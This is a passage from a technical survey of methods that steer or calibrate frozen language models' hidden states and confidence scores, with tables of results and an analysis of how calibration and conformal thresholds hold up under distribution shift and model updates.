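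*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares DoLa with three methods that edit hidden states: ITI and TruthX, which add a fixed "truthfulness" direction learned from labelled examples, and USteer, the paper's own method. The table shows the results, averaged over two sets of commonsense questions and two of mathematics problems, and the time per token.

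| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Time | Qwen2.5-3B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 45.4% | 12.5 ms | 70.2% | 21.5 ms |
| DoLa | 44.9% | 17.2 ms | 69.7% | 25.8 ms |
| ITI | 46.8% | 22.1 ms | 71.0% | 47.7 ms |
| TruthX | 46.4% | 21.9 ms | 70.3% | 50.2 ms |
| USteer | 48.2% | 12.8 ms | 71.5% | 22.8 ms |

DoLa improved results on some datasets and worsened them on others. Its largest effect was a drop from 37.8% to 31.5% on one of the mathematics datasets. It applies the same contrast at every token, regardless of the model's uncertainty, so it can also change tokens that were already correct.

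### Whether an edited model is still frozen

Every intervention in this section leaves the weights fixed, and removing the intervention restores the original model exactly. In that sense, even a model with edited hidden states is frozen. A controller that only adds text does not change the probabilities the network computes from a given text, but one that edits hidden states does. For example, adding one fixed vector to a layer's output at every token has the same effect as changing the layer's weights by adding a bias term.

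Editing the hidden states can damage the other abilities that freezing should protect. Luo and colleagues trained a small editing network on a task in which the model picks the more plausible of two explanations. The network raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on that task from 50.8% to 72.5% and also helped on a set of questions about physical common sense, but accuracy fell from 73.6% to 69.9% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most likely continuation of a text. Developers therefore need to test an edited model as thoroughly as a retrained one, although the edit is easier to undo.

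### Edits that change the answer

USteer edits hidden states at every token while the model writes, so it can change the answer. At each of several late layers, it applies the model's output calculation early to find the token that the layer favours. It then measures how well the hidden state z agrees with the weight vector w of that token:

g = (w·z)²/|z|²

It calculates the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would increase g fastest, and moves the state a short distance that way. For w = (1, 0) and z = (3, 4), g is 9/25 = 0.36 and the best direction is (0.8, −0.6). A step of length 1 gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises g to 0.56. (The real calculation also has to account for a rescaling step before the output.)

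The edit strengthens whichever token the layer already favours, whether or not it is correct. It therefore helps only to the extent that the late layers favour the right answer more often than the model finally chooses it. Both models improved on all four datasets, but the gains were small, averaging 2.9 points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen. The smallest gain was one question out of 254. USteer needs no training, but Liu and colleagues used validation questions to choose the strength of the edit separately for each dataset. The chosen values ranged from 0.03 to 0.9, so a developer would need labelled examples for each new task.

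In USteer, uncertainty determines the direction of the edit but not whether to make one. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses uncertainty to help decide when to make a fixed edit. The edit pushes the hidden states of a model that describes images towards what is visible in the picture. The system makes the edit when a risk score exceeds a threshold, and it lowers the threshold if the entropy of the previous token's probabilities was high. Without edits, 53% of the captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned an object that was not in the image. A fixed threshold reduced this to 32%, and the uncertainty-dependent threshold reduced it to 29%. A fixed threshold that triggered the edit as often as the uncertainty-dependent one reached 30.5%, so about half of the additional improvement came from better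 timing and half from editing more often.

### An edit that changes only the stated confidence

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the model's reported confidence without changing its answer. The method, probe-conditioned head intervention, acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. The frozen Qwen3-4B writes its reasoning, an answer to a mathematics problem, and then "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it is confident. It wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time.

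1. After the model has written its answer, the system supplies the six fixed tokens that lead up to the "yes" or "no".
2. At one or more of these tokens, a linear probe reads the hidden state at layer 18 and estimates the probability s that a "yes" would be unjustified.
3. If s is at least 0.5, the system multiplies the output of each attention head in layers 19 to 22 by 1 + (g − 1)s, where g is a number learned for that head. With g = 0.4 and s = 0.8, the factor is 0.52. If s is below 0.5, nothing changes.
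4. The model completes its computation and produces the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

Training adjusts only the 128 values of g. It pushes unjustified "yes" reports towards "no" and penalises any large loss of confidence in correct answers.

| Model and place of the edit | Calibration error | AUC | Wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no" | Correct answers changed from "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
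| Qwen3-4B, no edit | 21.9% | 0.665 | none | none |
| Qwen3-4B, first five tokens | 9.2% | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 11.7% | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemma3-4B, no edit | 26.3% | 0.768 | none | none |
| Gemma3-4B, first five tokens | 23.6% | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemma3-4B, last token | 16.9% | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |

The higher AUC shows that the edit adds information from the probe rather than only rescaling the stated confidence. A controller with access to the probe could therefore use the probe's score directly instead of the edit. Li and colleagues did not test this simpler option, though they did compare their method with steering along a fixed direction, which had almost no effect. The edit makes most sense where a person or another program relies on the model's own reported confidence. The much weaker effect on Gemma suggests that developers would have to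 tune the method for each model. The tests also cover only one kind of mathematics problem with a yes-or-no report.

### How an intervention can invalidate the score

Developers calibrate a confidence score on outputs generated under certain conditions, and an intervention changes those conditions. Retrying alone can let more wrong answers through, even without any edit. Suppose a threshold passes 10% of wrong answers on questions the model cannot answer correctly. If the controller retries whenever the score is below the threshold, and the scores of the attempts are independent, the chance that a wrong answer passes within three attempts is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. Each attempt's score is as well calibrated as before, but the system now selects attempts for their high scores.

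Editing hidden states can make the score less reliable. USteer is an extreme case because it deliberately raises a measure of confidence, so a high value after the edit may only mean that the edit worked.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by editing only layers after the one the probe reads. This protects the probe even when they edit several tokens in a row, because layer 18 at a later token draws only on layers below 18 at earlier tokens. The protection depends on the tokens being supplied. If the model generated them, an edit could change the next token, which would enter the network at the first layer and could then affect what the probe reads.

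Luo and colleagues faced the problem because they wanted one pass through the model to produce both a better answer and a reliable decision to abstain. Their system, YOPO ("You Only Pass Once"), uses the editing network described above to add a vector at three middle layers. The vector's direction and length depend on the input. The abstention score comes from a layer that the edits have already affected. It measures how far the hidden state lies along a fixed direction, which is the difference between the average state for texts that contain enough information to answer and the average for texts that do not.

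To repair the score, they trained a small correcting network to reconstruct the unedited hidden state from the edited one. Training requires no labels, only pairs of hidden states from running the same inputs with and without the edit. The table shows the AUC of the abstention score on HellaSwag, which they did not use to fit any component.

| Model | No edit | With edit | With edit and correction |
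|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.919 | 0.836 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.922 | 0.891 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.968 | 0.952 | 0.965 |

The correction recovered more than half of the loss at every size. Other ways of changing the 1.5-billion-parameter model did more damage. On the explanation task, an editing method called LoReFT lowered the AUC from 0.962 to 0.730, and a correcting network fitted to LoReFT raised it to 0.971. At 7 billion parameters, there was little loss to correct, and the complete system scored 0.858 on the explanation task with the correction and 0.880 without it.

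Luo and colleagues then tested YOPO on four question-answering datasets in which people had labeled whether each question can be answered from the supplied text. The table gives the share of questions handled correctly, which means giving the right answer if there is one and abstaining otherwise.

| Dataset | 1.5B, frozen model | 1.5B, YOPO | 3B, frozen model | 3B, YOPO | 7B, frozen model | 7B, YOPO |
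|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59.1% | 70.0% | 67.2% | 75.9% | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| RepLiQA | 43.9% | 78.8% | 60.2% | 84.2% | 62.2% | 84.9% |
| MuSiQue, curated | 56.0% | 65.4% | 58.5% | 68.2% | 62.5% | 72.1% |
| MuSiQue, full | 41.0% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 50.8% | 50.4% |

Counting two alternative editing methods, the system beat the frozen model in 31 of 36 settings. In 34 settings, it came within 3 points of a slower version that scores a second, unedited pass. All five failures were on the full version of MuSiQue, where the frozen model did fairly well by declining to answer on its own. The edit removed this behavior because the editing network was trained only on answerable questions. This also explains why the edit without the abstention score handled only 15% to 55% of questions correctly.

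Luo and colleagues fitted the editing network, the correction and the threshold to each dataset separately, so these results don't show that one YOPO system works across datasets. When they moved the editing network from the explanation task to HellaSwag, YOPO did no better than the abstention score on an unedited model at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They recommend switching the edit off where it doesn't improve answers.

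A developer who has graded examples can fix this most directly by calibrating the whole system with every intervention switched on. Conformal limits on the error rate then still hold, but if the developer later changes the strength of an edit or the number of attempts allowed, they will need to grade a new set of answers.

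## When the questions or the model change

Developers calibrate a controller on one set of questions and one version of a model, but both can change once the system is in use. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used for calibration and those encountered in use, can make the controller's probabilities wrong, its ranking wrong, or both.

### How the same score comes to mean something else

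Suppose a frozen model answers 1,000 calibration questions, 700 correctly and 300 wrongly. The controller gives a score of 0.80 to 60% of the correct answers (420) and 35% of the wrong ones (105). Of these 525 answers, 80% are correct, so the score is calibrated.

The same model now answers 1,000 harder questions and gets only 400 right. If correct and wrong answers still receive a score of 0.80 at the same rates as before, 240 correct answers and 210 wrong ones get that score, so only 53% of the answers with that score are correct. At τ = 0.70, releasing such an answer used to gain 0.10 on average and now loses 0.17.

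In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

where the base odds come from the model's overall accuracy. Here this gives 4 × (0.667/2.333) = 1.14, or a probability of 53%. The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every score, as the intercept b does in Platt scaling.

A developer can estimate the new accuracy π without grading any answers. The share of answers that score 0.80 has dropped from 52.5% to 45%, and solving 0.60π + 0.35(1 − π) = 0.45 gives π = 0.40. But this estimate relies on 60% of correct answers and 35% of wrong answers still scoring 0.80, which the developer can't confirm without grading some.

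*Grounding Probes* (2026) gives a real example, with probes that estimate the probability that a response contains something the supplied documents don't support. The probes were well calibrated over a pool of responses in which 34.9% had this fault. For two of the models that wrote the responses, the rate was near 10%, and the probes' F1 score at a cutoff of 0.5 fell to about 0.40. (F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are faulty with the share of faulty responses that get flagged.) By the formula above, an estimated probability of 50% in the pool would correspond to only about 17% for those two models.

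### A new mix of questions or a new relation

The base-rate correction assumes that correct answers still look the same to the controller, and that wrong ones do too. A change in the mix of topics can break this assumption, but the developer may still be able to correct for it. Suppose answers that score 0.80 are right 90% of the time on common topics and 50% on rare ones. If three quarters of these answers concern common topics, 80% are right overall. If the proportions reverse, 60% are right. The developer can calculate the new figure from the old calibration set by counting each example from a common topic as one third of an example and each from a rare topic as three.

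Now suppose accuracy on rare topics at this score also falls from 50% to 20%, perhaps because users have started asking about events after the model's training. Only 37.5% of the answers are now right, and the developer can't detect this by reweighting the old examples, because they all reflect the old accuracy. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, likewise state that reweighted conformal methods require the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. The developer must also know, or estimate very accurately, how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

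### Moving a probe to another dataset

Experiments are needed to tell whether hidden states relate to correctness in the same way after the questions or the model change. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict correctness from the hidden states of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probes used the hidden state at the token that completes the actual answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. When tested on the dataset they were trained on, the probes had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.95 in the six main comparisons.

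They then tested each probe on the other datasets in a collection of ten. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but the measure guarantees this by replacing any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC. A probe that ranks wrong answers above correct ones therefore counts as a success, although a controller using it would release the wrong answers. The transferred probes rarely beat the lowest token score in the answer, which is a better baseline than 0.5 and needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

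Other results at the time were more encouraging. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trains probes on many datasets at once and presents the results as evidence that models have a shared representation of truthfulness. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that transfer improved after training on more than 40 datasets.

Training on a smaller mixture of datasets did not help in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Using Qwen2.5-7B and seven datasets, they trained a probe on six and tested it on the seventh. On every kind of task, its AUC was substantially lower than that of a probe trained on the seventh dataset itself. A more elaborate detector, which sends each input to one of 16 small networks, did no better.

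They attribute the failure to geometry. The probes' weight vectors for different tasks mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and more similar probes transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). But calling the vectors "orthogonal" is an overstatement, because two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.3 is a real overlap. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found even lower similarities, at most 0.31 across five models. Yet a direction fitted on science questions improved results on TruthfulQA by 4.8 to 12.9 percentage points for three of the models, though some other transfers made results worse. A developer therefore can't tell from a low cosine whether a particular transfer will work.

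Some probes fail because they learned to recognise the task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied RAGTruth, a dataset of responses based on supplied material. Llama-2-7B made unsupported claims in 86% of the responses that turned structured data into text, and in about half of the answers and summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for four published detectors.

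Their own linear probe reached an AUC of 0.80 over the whole dataset but only 0.64 to 0.69 within a single task. It fell to 0.51 on SQuAD without retraining. Several of these AUCs equal the probe's recall exactly, which suggests that the researchers computed them from yes-or-no predictions. AUCs computed from the probe's full ranking may be somewhat higher, but it is hard to explain a drop to chance by the method of calculation.

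Better training labels can reduce the loss. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) adds the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trains a probe to predict whether that word is appropriate, to stop it from relying on cues such as answer length. An answer's length, style and topic don't predict the label, because correct and wrong answers each appear equally often with either word. The probe has to combine the added word with whatever information about correctness the hidden states contain. The table compares it with an ordinary probe that reads the end of the answer and predicts correctness. Both are small neural networks trained only on TriviaQA.

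| Model | Probe | AUC, TriviaQA | AUC, HaluEval | AUC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The balanced probe did better in five of the six transfers. The comparison is not exact, because the two probes read different tokens and the balanced probe's AUC measures how well it judges the added word. All three datasets consist of short factual questions, so the transfers are between similar tasks. *ICR Probe* (2025), which tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, reports an average AUC drop of 8.6% across datasets, compared with 10.2% and 11.7% for two older probes. The studies suggest that a probe remains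 partly useful on similar questions but may be useless on a different kind of task. Most of the studies used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

### Certified thresholds on new questions

A proven limit on the error rate also fails to hold when the task changes. Azizian and colleagues calibrated thresholds on six tasks so that the controller would accept at most 30% of wrong answers, then measured the share of wrong answers it accepted on the seventh.

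| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal for multiple tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method met the limit on average, but in a fifth of cases it accepted at least 47% of the wrong answers. The version designed for several tasks was much safer, but it rejected three quarters of the correct answers.

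In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models that choose from a list of options, for example to sort customer messages. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B had a calibration error of 0.08 on familiar tasks and an average of 0.18 across nine kinds of shifted input. Fine-tuning and temperature scaling lowered these errors to 0.04 and 0.08. They then held the model fixed, certified thresholds for a 10% error rate, and checked the released answers on the nine shifted sets for each of three training runs, 27 tests in total.

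How often the error rate exceeded 10% depended on the score. With a threshold on the highest option probability, it did so in 15 tests for Qwen3-0.6B and 5 for Qwen3-4B. With a small classifier that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two probabilities, it did so in 5 and 3 tests under the same certification procedure. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one cutoff on the top probability can't suit both a list of 4 options and a list of 77. On two of the sets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong, so no threshold could have released many answers safely.

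### Adjusting the threshold during use

If questions keep changing, a controller can move its threshold as results come in. Gibbs and Candès introduced this idea as adaptive conformal inference, for methods that output a set of possible answers. After each miss the next set gets larger, and after each success it gets slightly smaller. The corresponding rule for releasing answers is

new threshold = old threshold + γ(e − α)

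where α is the target, γ is a step size, and e is 1 if the system has just released a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, every released error raises the threshold by 0.009 and every other outcome lowers it by 0.001. The threshold stops drifting when one question in ten ends in a released error.

Gibbs and Candès prove a bound for their version that needs no assumption about the data. After T steps, the average error differs from α by at most

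(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

where α₁ is the starting value. For α₁ = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, the value they used in their experiments, this is 18 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 1.8 after 10,000. The guarantee therefore says little about the period just after a change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later version that adapts to the size of the shift without knowing it in advance.

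For a controller, the rule limits released errors as a share of all questions, but it doesn't limit selective risk, the error rate among released answers. Suppose α is 10%, half of the model's answers are wrong, and the score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The rule then settles at releasing 20% of the answers. One question in ten ends in a released error, as intended, but half of the released answers are wrong. In general, selective risk approaches α divided by coverage.

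The rule also needs feedback on whether each released answer was right. If users report only half of the errors, the unreported ones count as successes, and the true error rate settles at twice the target.

### Kotte's transfer experiment

Kotte calibrated thresholds for a 10% selective risk on one dataset and applied them to another. The 16 transfers went from finding names in news articles to finding them in social media posts or Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. The error rate exceeded 10% in 14 of the 16 transfers, both with a fixed threshold and with the online update at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. In the few cases that met the target, the system released almost nothing.

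The result for fixed thresholds is sound, but the online result is not a fair test of adaptive conformal inference. The update that Kotte prints has the opposite sign, α − e, so a released error lowers the threshold and lets more answers through. This fits the reported results on social media posts, where the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model withheld only 1% of its outputs although their average error was 53%. A working rule would have kept raising the threshold. Kotte also reports that the update cut violations from 60% to 4% of settings under gradual change. The printed sign could produce this too, because a threshold that rises after every success eventually blocks everything.

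A correct rule would also have missed the 10% target. On the new datasets, the models' error rates before any abstention were between 40% and 84%, so meeting the target required withholding at least a third of the outputs (the abstention floor). The rule's long-run error among released answers is 10% divided by coverage, the share of outputs released, so it exceeds 10% whenever the system withholds anything.

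Kotte's alternative is a monitor that grades every answer, including those it withholds. For each candidate threshold, the monitor keeps an upper bound on the average error rate of all answers so far that scored above that threshold. The system releases answers only at thresholds whose bound is below the target. The bound is "anytime-valid", meaning it holds at every moment simultaneously, so an operator can check it after each question without weakening the guarantee. This requires a wider margin. With 1,000 graded answers, δ = 0.1 and a single threshold, Kotte's formula adds 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for a Hoeffding bound checked once.

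The monitor stayed within the target on all 16 transfers by withholding almost every answer. It was more useful where the target was achievable. When a 14-billion-parameter model extracted data into JSON, the monitor released 65% of the outputs without an error.

Kotte argues that a system which sees only the results of released answers cannot have such a guarantee, because an opponent could make the first released answer wrong. But the opponent could do the same to the monitor, which also has to release each answer before learning whether it is right. The monitor's bound describes the average up to now and can't rule out a sudden collapse. In practice, grading everything helps because the system can find out whether a threshold is safe before it releases anything.

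### After a model update

A new version of the model can invalidate what the controller learned, because retraining can change what the numbers in a hidden state represent while a linear probe's weights stay the same. If the new version has hidden states of a different size, the old probe can't run at all. Even when the model stays the same, a probe can fail if it reads a different token. Bhandari and colleagues applied their probes at the end of the answer, without the added "True" or "False". The signal carried over on Gemma, fell almost to chance on Llama, and was not statistically significant on Qwen.

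A developer should therefore assume that a probe does not carry over until a test on graded answers from the new version shows otherwise. Bhandari and colleagues do, however, cite work from 2025 that found transfer between models for detecting errors about entities in long texts. A developer can still compute signals from token probabilities or repeated answers after an update, but these signals can rank answers less well, as they did on Llama-3.1-8B after the accuracy training described earlier. A better model also has a different base accuracy, so the rescaling, the threshold and any estimate of when deferring helps need new graded answers in every case.

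*Grounding Probes* avoids part of this work by reading the hidden states of a separate observer model, which processes the documents and the response. Four such probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89. The developer can replace the model that writes the responses and keep the observer and its probe, but the scores still need recalibrating, as the two low-error models above show.

The guarantee is hardest to keep when a model changes continuously. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital assistant that receives new LoRA weights every week while a rule-based checker marks its outputs. They point out that a test calibrated on an earlier version of the score isn't valid for later versions. As the model changes, their method runs a betting test of the kind described earlier for each threshold. For each question, it uses the most permissive threshold that has passed,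 based only on information from before that question.

Their theorem limits the error rate among released answers to α plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. It assumes that errors become more common as confidence falls and that the model drifts only slowly between updates. The limit covers only the faults that the checker detects. The method is useful mainly where the check comes too late to block the answer.

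### Inputs that produce false confidence

Small changes to a question can mislead both a model and its controller. Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, leaving only wrong answers. Their full system, certified for a 10% error rate, still answered about 60% of these questions with either Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-4B. With Qwen3-0.6B, it abstained on 40% of them, compared with 49% of ordinary questions, although the two sets of questions differ. Adding an option that nearly duplicated another lowered the frozen Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 73% to 59%, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

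Detectors trained on hidden states have similar weaknesses. Azizian and colleagues cite a study in which adding negations to statements lowered one well-known probe's accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points. Bhandari and colleagues cite another in which probes were sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors.

Nobody designed these changes to raise a confidence score. A harder test would be a person who tries many wordings of a question and keeps those whose answers the controller releases. Like repeated attempts, this selects for the controller's mistakes. Conformal guarantees don't cover this case, because questions chosen in response to the controller are not exchangeable with the calibration questions.

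### What a deployer can check

The first thing to measure on a new source of questions is the frozen model's error rate when it answers every question. A random sample of 100 graded answers estimates this rate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect a rise from 30% to 60%. If the rate is 60% and the target is 10%, even a perfect controller would have to abstain on about 56% of questions, and the deployer may prefer a better model.

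The sample should include answers that the controller would withhold. Without them, nobody can tell whether the threshold has become too strict or whether the score still ranks correct answers above wrong ones. If the ranking still holds, refitting the rescaling may be enough, but if AUC is close to 0.5, the controller needs a new signal.

Automatic monitoring can indicate when to draw a new sample. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each option with how often it had before. This detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common the categories were, while monitors of confidence and hidden states missed them. But an alarm doesn't show which answers are wrong, and an input's distance from familiar ones predicted individual errors with an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.54.

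The graded sample also shows whether the controller is still worth using. Suppose that 80 of 200 new answers are correct, and that the controller would release 50, of which 30 are correct. With τ = 0.70, the average scores are

always answer: 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30

controller: 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.70) = −0.025

always abstain: 0

The controller is much better than answering every question, but the system should abstain on all of them until someone recalibrates it. This was true of Terven and colleagues' selector on NQ-Open. A deployer should also try a rule based only on question type, since such a rule did about as well as four published detectors on RAGTruth.
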